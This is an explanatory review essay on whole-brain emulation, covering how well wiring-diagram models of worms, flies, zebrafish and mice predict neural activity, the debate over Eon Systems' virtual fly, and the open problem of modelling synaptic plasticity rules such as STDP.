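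Few people have worked on the problem, either. Dalrymple believes people did very little work toward uploading a worm from 2014 through 2017. He thinks the project was a bad career choice for academics because it required simultaneous advances in genetics, optics, computer vision and modeling, and a partial success would have been hard to publish. A commenter on the 2021 post compares uploading a worm to landing a rocket on its tail. Airliners could land automatically in 1964, but no rocket landed on its tail until 1993, and SpaceX first landed an orbital booster that way in 2015. The delay in landing rockets may have had as much to do with money as with difficulty.

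The second reading has better support so far. The wiring diagram lacks information that any model needs, and the worm-wide perturbation experiment that could supply some of it is only three years old. The best evidence for the first reading is that Randi and colleagues couldn't get a good fit even when they chose the connection strengths and signs to match their own data. Nobody will ever measure everything about a worm, so supporters of the second reading could always blame missing data. Their claim is testable only if they say in advance which measurements would be enough.

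### Collecting the missing measurements

In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Edward Boyden and Konrad Körding (2025) say that existing worm datasets are too small to support a model of the whole animal, and that molecules, wiring and activity were measured in different worms. Boyden helped develop optogenetics, and Körding co-wrote the study of the microprocessor.

One proposal is to activate single neurons and groups of neurons in a living worm while recording the rest of its nervous system. Each measured relation between inputs and outputs would become one piece of a simulation. Researchers would then preserve the same worm, expand it, and map its wiring and molecules. With data from enough worms, they could work out which molecules give a neuron its electrical properties. To test the simulation, they would disable an ion channel or stimulate a neuron in it, do the same in a living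 worm, and compare the results.

An earlier version of the plan, from 2023, assumed thousands of hours of experiments, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no public budget for it. A simple calculation shows where the hours go. At Randi and colleagues' pace of one stimulation every 30 seconds, testing each of 300 neurons ten times would take

300 × 10 × 30 seconds = 25 hours.

But neurons can have effects together that they don't have separately. Activating each of the 44,850 possible pairs ten times would take about 3,700 hours and, at 40 minutes per worm, about 5,600 worms. Testing every group of three would take 42 years on one microscope. Experimenters can therefore measure single neurons and perhaps all the pairs, but they need a model to predict what larger groups will do.

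Researchers could decide between the two readings by fitting a model to the responses to single neurons and some of the pairs, then testing it on combinations and worms they had held back.

| Result | Reading it favors |
|---|---|
| The model predicts the new responses, and known fitting methods were enough | The worm was under-measured |
| Errors keep shrinking as researchers add worms | The worm is still under-measured |
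| Errors stop shrinking while they are still much larger than the variation between repeated trials | Interpretation is the bottleneck, or the experiments are missing a whole type of signal |
| The data stay the same, and a new method of analysis makes the model work | Interpretation was the bottleneck |

The third result would be ambiguous, but researchers could test their fitting method on a simulated worm such as c302, as the Carboncopies Foundation plans to do with artificial brains. If the method worked on the simulated worm but failed on the living one, the living worm would probably be doing something that nobody has yet measured or included in the equations.

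## What wiring predicts in flies, fish and mice

A fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but models built from its wiring diagram have made better predictions, partly because the tests were easier. Randi and colleagues scored their worm model on the size of each neuron's response, while most tests of the best-known fly model check only whether a neuron takes part in a particular reflex.

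### A fly brain with one adjustable number

That model, which reproduces the fly's feeding response to sugar, comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It contains 127,400 neurons, all of which follow the same version of the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

T dv/dt = g − (v − V_rest)

τ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the voltage, g is the input still acting on the neuron from recent spikes, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45. After a spike, the neuron cannot spike again for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes g in each downstream neuron by

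w = ± (number of synapses between the two neurons) × W_syn

The sign is positive if the spiking neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues inferred each neuron's type from software predictions of its neurotransmitter.

They adjusted only W_syn, which sets the effect of one synapse, and took every other value from earlier work. They chose 0.275 millivolts because it made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With these values, one synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so roughly 160 excitatory synapses must act together to make it spike.

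MN9's response to sugar is not a prediction, because Shiu and colleagues tuned W_syn to produce it. But they did not specify which other neurons carry the signal. To check that the wiring mattered, they shuffled the connection weights at random. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real weights and in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones. The comparison somewhat favors the real wiring, since they tuned W_syn for it.

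They then compared the model with living flies, using light to switch individual cell types on or off.

| Prediction about a cell type | Correct |
|---|---|
| Responds to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Triggers feeding when activated (the same ten types) | 8 of 10 |
| Is necessary for feeding on sugar | 3 of 5 |
| Lifts the proboscis when activated (a separate screen) | 10 of 11 |
| Does not lift the proboscis when activated (same screen) | 91 of 95 |
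| Is necessary for the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Is not necessary for the response to water | 4 of 5 |

Of 164 predictions of this kind, 91 per cent were right. The screen of 106 cell types inflates that figure, because only 14 of them lifted the proboscis and always guessing "no" would have been right for 87 per cent of the 106. Without the screen, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent. The model still did well in the screen, identifying 10 of the 14 with one false alarm.

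Some of the predictions went beyond what was already known. The model predicted that taste neurons labeled by the receptor Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to low concentrations of salt, would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not fully suppress it on strong sugar. It predicted that bitter-sensing neurons would suppress feeding on both. Shiu and colleagues confirmed both predictions by activating each group of neurons in real flies.

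The model also worked on a circuit that Shiu and colleagues had not used to tune it, in which touch neurons on the antennae make the fly groom them. Two groups of these neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell, and recordings confirmed it, although the wiring diagram might suggest that both would. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, but the team had not yet tested that explanation in flies.

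The model's errors also suggest what it is missing. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Phantom appears to be inhibitory and connects to another inhibitory neuron, so it may trigger feeding by lifting that neuron's inhibition. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent unless something excites them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also failed to predict that a cell type called Usnea matters for feeding. Flies fed less when the team silenced Usnea and when they disrupted its processing of neuropeptides, so Usnea probably relies on these chemical signals, which the model omits.

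Raising or lowering W_syn by 30 per cent, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, reduced accuracy only to between 85 and 88 per cent. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, but the model treats it as always inhibitory. Making it excitatory instead did more damage than changing W_syn. Bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the screen's false alarm rate rose from 1 to 16 per cent. For this reflex, knowing whether a connection excites or inhibits seems more important than knowing the exact strength of a synapse.

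### A visual system trained to see motion

Lappalainen and colleagues gave their neurons different properties, and used a task to find them. They modeled the pathways that detect motion in the fly's optic lobe, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1.5 million connections. The strength of each connection is

weight = sign × s × (number of synapses)

where s is the strength of one synapse and is the same for every connection between the same two cell types. The model has 734 unknown values: about 600 values of s, plus a resting voltage and a time constant for each type of cell. Without the wiring diagram, there would have been well over a million.

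Lappalainen and colleagues built the wiring by combining partial reconstructions into a standard pattern and repeating it 721 times across the visual field. The result is not the wiring of any one fly, but the approach is reasonable because the optic lobe is very regular.

The researchers set the 734 values by feeding video clips to the model's light-sensing cells and training the network to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. They used no recordings of neural activity. A second network converted the neurons' activity into an estimate of motion. It received the activity at only one instant, so the fly model had to compare past and present itself.

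After training 50 versions, they compared the ten that did the task best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The ten models' median prediction of whether a cell type responds more to light or to dark was right for all 32 types where experiments had established the answer. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5, the neurons where sensitivity to the direction of motion first appears.

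Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the information to see which predictions survived.

| What the model had | Light or dark preference | Direction of motion |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random values for the 734 unknowns | Accurate | Poor |
| Training, with signs and connections between cells but no synapse counts | Accurate | Identified direction-selective cells, but not which direction they prefer |
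| Training, with connections between cell types only | Poor | Poor |

A cell's preference for light or dark depends largely on whether the signals reaching it have been inverted along the way, which the wiring and signs show. To detect motion, a circuit has to compare the current input with the input from a moment ago, so some signals must arrive later than others. The wiring diagram doesn't include those delays, and the model learned them in training.

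Even with both wiring and training, the 50 models fell into three groups in their predictions for T4c, a cell that responds to upward motion. One group correctly predicted a preference for upward motion, another predicted downward, and the third predicted no preferred direction. The downward group's average task error was only 0.4 per cent higher than the correct group's. These two groups also made different predictions about whether two of T4c's input cells prefer light or dark. An experimenter who recorded T4c alone could therefore reject the wrong models and learn about its inputs as well.

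This method is promising for circuits whose function is known, such as the motion pathway. For most of the brain, nobody knows what task to train the model on, and many regions probably perform several. Because someone has to choose the task, this kind of model fitting requires at least a rough explanation of what the circuit does.

*Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses the connections of six cell types in the optic lobe to predict that they detect the orientation of edges, as part of a circuit for seeing shapes. Seung left the prediction for experimenters to test.

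### How many neurons researchers need to record

*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) used its teacher and student networks to study how many recordings it takes to choose between the possibilities that wiring leaves open. Two of the networks had wiring from real flies, one from a movement circuit in the larva and the other from the adult's head-direction system, which works as a compass.

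After training on the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, a student could predict the activity of the others well above chance if it shared the teacher's wiring, but not otherwise.

The minimum number of recorded neurons depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the network's size. Dimensionality is roughly how many numbers are needed to describe what the whole network is doing at one moment. In a compass circuit, for example, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the animal turns. The bump's position and height describe most of the activity, whether the ring has 50 neurons or 5,000.

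This is encouraging for large brains, since it suggests that emulating a mouse might not require recordings from all 70 million neurons. But nobody knows the dimensionality of a mouse brain's activity across everything a mouse does, and it could be very high. Predictions "well above chance" could also be far less accurate than an emulation needs.

### Forecasting a fish without its wiring

Researchers will soon be able to test these ideas on a whole vertebrate brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) provides recordings of 71,721 neurons from the zebrafish larva that Harvard, Janelia and Google are mapping, along with a standard test for predicting their activity. The fish's wiring diagram was still unfinished, so the test so far measures how well models forecast activity from earlier activity.

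The fish's head was held still, but it could move its tail while it watched moving patterns and other displays for about two hours. A model is given either 4 or 256 images of the fish's brain activity, taken 0.9 seconds apart, and must predict the next 32, or about half a minute of activity. The score is the average difference between each neuron's predicted and actual brightness.

The models usually beat simple forecasts. One such forecast is each neuron's average response when the fish saw the same display before. With four images as input and 32 steps to predict, only 53 of 120 model runs beat this average. More surprisingly, time-series models that could use the activity of other neurons showed no clear advantage over those that predicted each neuron from its own past.

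If neurons drive one another, information about other neurons ought to help forecast a neuron's activity. The models may have used that information poorly, as Lueckmann and colleagues suspect. Slow imaging may also be a cause. A signal takes a few milliseconds to cross a synapse, so it can cross hundreds of synapses between one image and the next. A wiring diagram may therefore improve these forecasts less than it would with faster recordings.

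The best model designed by people predicts one step ahead with an error of 0.0182, measured as brightness relative to each neuron's baseline. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system designed a model that matched this score with 190 times less computing. It is hard to say how good 0.0182 is, because brain activity is partly random and nobody knows the lowest possible error. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that one of the leading models has no body and does not represent how the fish's senses affect its brain or how its brain moves its tail.

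A simulated fish gives some idea of what might change when wiring data become available. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used an existing simulation of how a zebrafish turns and swims to follow moving stripes. They recorded the activity of 36 simulated units and had an AI system search for models that predicted it. They trained the models on three patterns of motion and kept a fourth for testing.

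The best model found without wiring information was almost ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods on the familiar patterns, but did much worse on the new one because it had learned shortcuts that worked only for the patterns it was trained on. The researchers then gave the search a description of how the circuit was organized and which units were connected, but no connection strengths. The resulting model handled the new pattern well. It also recovered which connections were excitatory or inhibitory and roughly how strong they were, with less than a thirtieth of the earlier model's error.

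The study also showed that a correct model can score poorly on forecasting. When the researchers ran the correct equations without information about what the fish was seeing, the simulated activity died away and predicted the real activity less accurately than an average of past activity did. They therefore recommend testing models on new stimuli or perturbations, and giving them the activity of the animal's sensory neurons as input.

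The simulated result came from a tiny circuit with no noise, hidden neurons or unknown chemical signals. Randi and colleagues did something similar with a real worm, fitting connection strengths to measured responses, and the agreement was still poor. Results from zebrafish will show whether the simulated result was too optimistic or the worm is a special case.

Mouse data are further from a test of this kind. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, the MICrONS dataset has nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons with both wiring and recorded activity, about a tenth of the neurons in the sample and less than 0.02% of those in the brain. Modelers have used the dataset to set the starting connections of artificial networks, which then did better at decision-making tasks than networks without this constraint. Cortical wiring is therefore a useful starting point for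 training, but better task performance doesn't establish that the wiring can predict what a mouse's neurons will do.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walked toward banana slices, stopped to clean off dust and then ate, while a display beside it showed flickering neurons. The company's chief executive said on X that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, and the claim drew millions of views.

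A few days later the company explained how the fly worked in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When the fly gets dusty, for example, the following happens:

1. The program activates touch neurons on the antennae in the brain model.
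2. The brain model calculates the next 15 milliseconds of activity, and the neurons that command grooming fire.
3. The program converts their firing into an instruction to groom.
4. A controller in the body model works out how to move the legs, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

Eon's team set by hand how strongly each stimulus activates the sensory neurons and how strongly each command neuron affects the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. The demonstration used only a few: two for steering, one for forward speed and some for grooming, plus MN9 for feeding.

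The body model's controllers produced the walking. They had learned to imitate real flies, so they could coordinate the legs when given a speed and direction. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. In a real fly, thousands of neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, and the demonstration included none of them.

The team also ran the Lappalainen model on what the virtual fly saw and passed the results to the brain model. Eon calls this activity "decorative" because it had little effect on the fly's behavior. Looming objects activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the virtual body could not yet flee.

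Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that such a skilled body hides the faults of the brain directing it. Even a random signal can look like a fly's behavior if the body's controller turns it into well-formed steps. The world in the video was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. The foundation adds that the flickering neurons on screen came from the vision model, while a different model directed the body.

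The objection about the body is right, and Brunton and colleagues' hybrid animal, in which a worm's nervous system walked a fly's body, illustrates it well. But the wiring probably contributed to the demonstration, because the brain model matched a few stimuli to the right commands. Shiu and colleagues found that sugar almost never activates MN9 when the weights are shuffled, so a shuffled model would rarely have triggered feeding.

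A short program could have done that too, with rules such as "if there is dust, groom" and "if there is sugar, eat". Eon's post reports no comparison with such a program or with a shuffled brain. Eon's contribution was getting the brain and body models to run together. The video added little evidence about what wiring can predict, because the brain model had already produced the feeding and grooming responses without a body in 2024.

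Eon's own post makes much more modest claims than the announcement did. It says the brain model largely lacks hunger, hormones, learning and other changes of state, and that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviors. It also says the results don't prove structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. The company expects a wider range of behavior to require more recordings, more detailed control of the body and additional learning.

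### What would count as an emulation of a fly

The Carboncopies Foundation proposes to judge an emulation by how closely its internal activity matches the animal's. For a virtual fly, the foundation would check whether its compass behaves like a real one, whether its responses change with its internal state, and whether it has the memories of a particular fly.

The compass test looks practical because, according to Shiu and colleagues, a similar model has already reproduced the dynamics of that circuit. The foundation's broader demand is that more than 100,000 neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as in a living fly. This can't be checked yet because nobody can record that many of a fly's neurons individually. The test of memories applies only to a copy of one individual, so an emulation of a typical fly could fail it and still be a good emulation.

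The 2024 brain model comes surprisingly close to meeting the minimum requirements that Zanichelli and colleagues set out. It covers about 91 per cent of the brain's neurons, enough to pass their 90 per cent threshold but not their 95 per cent one. It also has synapse-level wiring and produces spikes. However, every neuron has the same electrical properties, so the model hardly represents the diversity of cell types.

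### Timing, hunger and a wider range of behavior

Wiring has best predicted which neurons matter for a reflex and whether they promote or suppress it. Another group extended this to a third behavior. They activated sugar-sensing and walking neurons together in Shiu's model and correctly identified neurons that make a fly stop walking.

Timing is harder to predict from wiring. In Shiu's model, a signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next neuron regardless of the axon's length, and every neuron responds at the same speed. Shiu and colleagues warn that the absolute firing rates are unlikely to be right, and they compare only broad differences between conditions. Lappalainen and colleagues reproduced the time course of responses in most of the cells they examined around the motion detectors, but only after training the time constants on a task.

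An animal's internal state can also change its behavior without changing its wiring, so a hungry fly and a full one with identical connections can respond differently to the same drop of sugar. The review *Connectomes* calls a simulation built from wiring "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state". Shiu's group had already found that hunger acts on the feeding circuit mainly through the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the cells they connect to. A modeler could therefore imitate a full fly by making those cells less responsive. Doing the same for every internal state would require similar experiments throughout the brain.

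*Connectomes* also argues that models with such simple neurons can make predictions about populations but not single cells. That seems too strong for the fly, because its brain has only one of the touch-responsive grooming cells on each side, and the model correctly predicted which inputs would activate it.

Newer studies use stricter controls to test how much of a model's success depends on the exact wiring. Shuffling all the weights, as Shiu and colleagues did, also changes the total input each neuron receives, which could itself disrupt the reflex. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) separates these effects in a model of a fly larva's brain. The overall size of the response depends on the number and strength of the neurons' connections. The exact wiring determines where each input goes and also shapes patterns of activity in the mushroom body, a center for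 learning.

If that holds in adults, a model with the wrong wiring could still produce realistic amounts of activity, and a test of overall activity alone would miss the mistake. Errors in the wiring map could also matter. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) cites a study of the fly's compass circuit in which two reconstructions could differ as much as two individual flies do, and the differences were enough to stop trained models of the circuit from working.

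It also cites work on sensorimotor behavior in an untrained model built from the connectome of the brain and nerve cord. Such models could test wiring much more severely than Eon's demonstration did, because researchers could remove the ready-made walking controller and leave the model itself to coordinate the legs. The complete male fly map includes the connected brain and nerve cord that this work needs, and Eon lists adding the nerve cord among its next steps.

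## Whether an emulation could learn

Most models built from wiring diagrams, including those of the fly and the worm, have synapses that stay fixed while the model runs. Such a model can respond to a stimulus, but the stimulus has no lasting effect on it. The LessWrong memo on how much emulation research would speed up AI suggests that a human emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not longer.

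Emulation is a route to machine intelligence only if researchers can also copy how brains change. A fixed copy of an accountant's brain would still know accounting, but it would forget a client's instructions once they faded from its current neural activity. A fixed generic emulation would start without anyone's skills and could never learn any.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by the longest timescale over which they can learn, from no learning to seconds, days and years. But they say their long report offers "only a glimpse" of plasticity.

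### Four timescales

Brains change at several speeds, and the slower changes are less well understood.

| What changes | Timescale | What researchers know |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages and spikes | Milliseconds | Standard equations, tested for decades |
| Temporary strength of a synapse | Up to seconds | Simple models that work fairly well |
| Lasting strength of a synapse | Minutes to hours | Several rules, mostly from tissue in dishes |
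| Which neurons connect | Days to weeks | Observations, but few rules |

Temporary changes in synaptic strength may be fairly easy to model. In *Excitatory and Feed-Forward Inhibitory Hippocampal Synapses Work Synergistically as an Adaptive Filter*, Klyachko and Stevens (2006) tested hippocampal synapses with natural spike patterns at close to body temperature. Excitatory and inhibitory synapses each switched between two nearly constant strengths, one for quiet periods and one for rapid firing. During rapid firing, excitatory synapses became stronger and inhibitory ones became weaker. The exact pattern of spikes within a burst made little difference, so a model may not need to reproduce it perfectly.

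At the slow end, researchers can see the wiring change but can't predict how each synapse will change. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* followed inhibitory synapses in the hippocampus of mice for two weeks. When the mice learned to fear a signal, the synapses on dendrites rearranged, while those at the start of the axon became more stable. Most excitatory synapses sit on small bumps called dendritic spines. The review *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice* reports that a third of the new spines in the first phase of learning appear in clusters, mostly pairs of neighbors. These findings are averages, but an emulation would have to determine which particular neurons form a new synapse and when.

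Learning changes more than synapses. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* points out that neurons also adjust how easily they fire, and can switch the neurotransmitter they release. An emulation might need rules for these changes too.

### Spike-timing-dependent plasticity

The best-known rule for lasting change is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. If the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, it may have helped to cause the second spike, and the synapse grows stronger. If it fires just afterward, the synapse grows weaker. Bi and Poo (2001), in *Synaptic Modification by Correlated Activity*, give a formula fitted to measurements from laboratory cultures of hippocampal neurons:

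ΔW = 0.777 × e^(−Δt/16.8) when Δt is positive

ΔW = −0.273 × e^(Δt/33.7) when Δt is negative

Here Δt is the time in milliseconds from the start of the synapse's effect on the receiving neuron to that neuron's spike. ΔW is the proportional change in the synapse's strength after 60 such pairings.

Suppose a synapse starts with a strength of 1. If the receiving neuron fires 10 milliseconds after the input arrives, 60 pairings raise the strength by 0.777 × e^(−10/16.8), or 0.43, to 1.43. If the neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the input arrives, the strength falls by 0.20 to 0.80. When the gap is 40 milliseconds, the rise is only about 7 per cent and the fall about 8 per cent.

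A computer could apply this rule with little computation, because the change at each synapse depends only on when the two neurons it connects fired. The memo estimates that plasticity would roughly double the storage per synapse, from 16 to 32 bytes. A human brain's 170 trillion synapses would then need a little over 5 petabytes, about as much as the supercomputer El Capitan holds in memory.

But the formula fails when neurons fire quickly. *Spike-timing dependent plasticity* (Sjöström and Gerstner, 2010) describes pairs of spikes 10 milliseconds apart, repeated 25 times a second. Each new input then arrives 30 milliseconds after the receiving neuron's previous spike, so the formula adds some weakening for every pair. As a result, it predicts less strengthening at high rates, but experiments show more. A rule based on groups of three spikes, two from the receiving neuron and one from the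 sender, fits those experiments better.

The rule also differs between synapses. Bi and Poo list connections in one layer of the cortex that weaken regardless of which neuron fires first, and synapses in electric fish where the usual order is reversed. To build an emulation, researchers would need to know which rule applies to which synapse.

### Why the rule may not hold in a living brain

The formula was based on neurons growing in a dish at room temperature, whose spikes the experimenters paired once a second. The fluid around them contained about 3 millimoles of calcium per liter, while the fluid in a living rodent's hippocampus contains about 1.3, and always less than 1.8. This matters because calcium entering the receiving cell helps determine whether a synapse changes. In the usual account, a large influx strengthens the synapse and a moderate one weakens it.

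Inglebert, Aljadeff and colleagues repeated the experiment in slices of hippocampus at several calcium levels (*Synaptic plasticity rules with physiological calcium levels*, 2020). They used 100 pairings when the sending neuron fired first and 150 when the receiving neuron fired first.

| Calcium (millimoles per liter) | Pairings | Sender fires first | Receiver fires first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Single spikes, about one pairing every 3 seconds | +24% | −32% |
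| 1.8 | Same | −27% | −29% |
| 1.3 | Same | No change | No significant change |
| 1.3 | Three receiver spikes per pairing | No significant change | −39% |
| 1.3 | Single spikes, 10 pairings a second | +29% | −25% |

At the calcium level closest to a living brain's, the standard procedure had no effect. The classic pattern returned when the neurons fired faster, so STDP may still operate in living brains, but only during some kinds of activity. A model that applied the formula to every pair of spikes would keep changing synapses that should stay as they are.

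The same doubt applies to other brain regions. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* simulated connections in the neocortex at a realistic calcium level and found that strengthening them required at least 30 spikes a second. In the cerebellum, *Cerebellar learning using perturbations* used lower calcium and other more natural conditions and got results that conflicted with the accepted rule.

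Experiments on living animals have given mixed results. *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Inglebert and Debanne, 2021) describes a study of adult rats in which synapses rarely strengthened and weakening disappeared within 5 to 10 minutes. Most such studies use anesthetized animals, whose neuromodulators are probably much less active than usual. Dopamine can turn weakening into strengthening at the same synapses, so a formula based only on spike times is incomplete. Age may also matter, since most slice experiments use tissue from young animals. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) adds that animals often learn too quickly for dozens of repeated pairings to occur.

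Other evidence supports STDP. *Wired together, change together* found that the millisecond timing of spikes predicted lasting changes in how strongly excitatory neurons in the hippocampus drove a type of inhibitory neuron. The rule may hold for some connections but not others.

### Learning in a single trial

Millisecond timing is hard to reconcile with behavior because animals often have to link events that happen seconds apart. Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) could explain how they do so. It occurs in place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. A long electrical surge in the neuron's dendrites strengthens inputs that were active within several seconds of it, and a single surge can make the neuron fire in a new spot.

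*Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1* recorded the voltage of 26 place cells in mice. In 12 of them, spontaneous voltage surges moved the location where the cell fired most by rapidly overwriting the strengths of existing synapses. The surges became about 50 times as frequent, relative to ordinary spikes, after the experimenters moved the reward. An emulation with only spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) would miss this kind of learning, called behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP). Nobody yet knows which molecules preserve a record of the inputs for several seconds, or whether BTSP operates outside this part of the hippocampus.

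Even a single neuron may use more than one rule to change its synapses. *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (2025) tracked single synapses in the motor cortex of mice as they learned a movement. Synapses on a neuron's upper dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as their neighbors, while those on its lower dendrites followed a different rule. A model that treats each neuron as a point would have to add each synapse's location, which a detailed wiring map does contain.

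### Seeing the same synapse twice

To find a plasticity rule, researchers need to know a synapse's strength before and after some activity, and what the activity was. Electron and expansion microscopy can show every synapse in a piece of tissue, but only once, because both methods destroy the tissue. By the STDP formula, a synapse imaged at a strength of 1.43 could have started at 1 and strengthened by 43 per cent, or started at 1.79 and weakened by 20 per cent.

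Comparing the brains of trained and untrained animals mostly reveals average differences. A synapse in one mouse usually has no exact counterpart in another, so researchers can't tell how strong it would have been without training.

Microscopes that work on living tissue avoid this problem for a small number of synapses. Two-photon microscopes can image the same dendritic spines repeatedly over days or weeks, though a spine's size is only an indirect measure of its synapse's strength. *All-optical voltage interrogation for probing synaptic plasticity in vivo* measures strength more directly. It uses light to activate the neurons that send signals to chosen cells in the cerebellum of awake mice, and a new voltage sensor to image the responses in the receiving cells' dendrites. The sensor detects voltage changes too small to cause a spike, so experimenters can test the same connections before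 and after learning.

These methods cover a tiny part of the brain, but that may be enough. If all synapses of one type follow the same rule, researchers need to observe only a sample of each type under the right range of conditions. However, nobody knows how many types and conditions that would involve.

### The cost of finding the rules

The memo proposes using neurons grown from stem cells to find the rules. For each measurement, researchers would stimulate a neuron of known type in a chosen chemical environment, preserve it after a set time and record the state of its molecules. Each measurement would cost roughly $30 to $100 and show only one moment, because preserving the neuron kills it.

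| Number of measurements | Rough total cost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5 million |
| 1 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | $500 million to $1 billion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion |

The memo describes these estimates as rough, and they were made with help from the AI model Claude. Growing each batch of neurons would take one to three months, regardless of funding.

The number of measurements needed is much less certain than the price of each. Suppose there are 1,000 types of neuron, and researchers test each with ten patterns of input, in ten chemical environments, at ten points in time:

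1,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1 million measurements

If two more factors matter, such as a hormone and a genetic difference, and each needs ten settings, the total rises to 100 million. This assumes one measurement per combination, which might not be enough because neurons vary. But fewer measurements might be needed if a good model could predict the results for many combinations without testing them.

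Researchers who grow neurons in dishes could also repeat the mistake that made the STDP formula unreliable. Even if they set the calcium correctly, they might leave out some other condition that matters in a living brain. They would need to check the resulting rules against living animals, using methods such as the voltage imaging in mice.

Another option is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse, which would show every step of a change instead of one moment but is far more expensive at present. One simulation took ten days on one computer node to cover ten seconds of a single signaling pathway in one dendritic spine. The memo estimates that a simulation long and detailed enough to reveal a plasticity rule would cost $20,000 to $2 million, even with software adapted for GPUs. Better algorithms could greatly reduce that cost, whereas growing a neuron will always take time.

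### Shared rules and individual differences

The memo's main reason for optimism is that researchers may have to find the rules of synaptic change only once. According to the memo, people differ mostly in their wiring and largely share the molecular machinery that changes synapses, so later emulations could reuse the rules found for the first. This is plausible for a generic emulation, which needs only one normal set of rules. Copying a particular person might require new measurements if that person's genes alter the rules.

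However, fairly small chemical changes can affect learning. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories, and lack of sleep disrupts their storage. Some antidepressants change how people process emotions, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think. According to the memo, the rules probably depend on molecular details that simple formulas omit. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might gradually come to resemble someone on long-term medication.

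That would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to preserve a person, but a less serious one for machine intelligence. People who take antidepressants or sleep badly are still intelligent and able to learn. These examples suggest that an emulation could tolerate some errors, at least if they resemble changes that real brains survive.

Other errors could stop it from working at all. When two neurons fire at random relative to each other, the net effect of STDP depends on the area under each half of the curve. Bi and Poo calculate areas of 0.16 for strengthening and 0.18 for weakening, so random firing slightly weakens a synapse. If a modeler overestimated the strengthening by 15 per cent, random firing would strengthen the synapse instead. The receiving neuron would then fire more, which could strengthen its inputs further until activity ran out of control. Modelers can prevent this by limiting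 each synapse's strength or adding a process that keeps firing rates steady, as Sjöström and Gerstner describe. But unless these safeguards match the brain's own, the model may be stable and still learn the wrong things.

Finding these rules is model fitting, the second of the three jobs of interpretation. It doesn't require explaining why a rule helps an animal learn, but it does require measurements of change, which a wiring map can't supply. For now, the lack of these measurements seems to be the larger obstacle. Inglebert and colleagues could fit a calcium-based model once they had tested several calcium levels, but the earlier high-calcium data alone couldn't have shown what happens at 1.3 mM, however carefully they were analyzed.

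## Whether AI can do the interpreting

The argument that interpretation will lag the data by decades assumes that people will do most of the interpreting. Guitchounts spent a year making sense of recordings from one experiment, and few laboratories can spare many people for such work. Software already does most of the first job, reconstruction, and tools such as PATHFINDER are taking over the proofreading. It is less clear how much AI can help with model fitting and explanation.

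### Networks trained on recordings

One way to use AI for model fitting is to train an artificial neural network on recordings of neurons alone, ignoring the wiring. Researchers record an animal's neurons while showing it a video, then feed the same video to the network, which predicts how strongly each neuron responded. Software repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its predictions and the recordings. Researchers then test whether the trained network can predict responses to videos not used in training.

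The leading example is a model of the mouse visual cortex built at Stanford with outside collaborators. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, compares it to a flight simulator. The team recorded more than 900 minutes of brain activity from eight mice watching action films such as Mad Max, according to The Ticker's *AI horizons digital twins are accurate and transforming future brain science*. Stanford Medicine says the model can predict how tens of thousands of neurons will respond to new videos and images.

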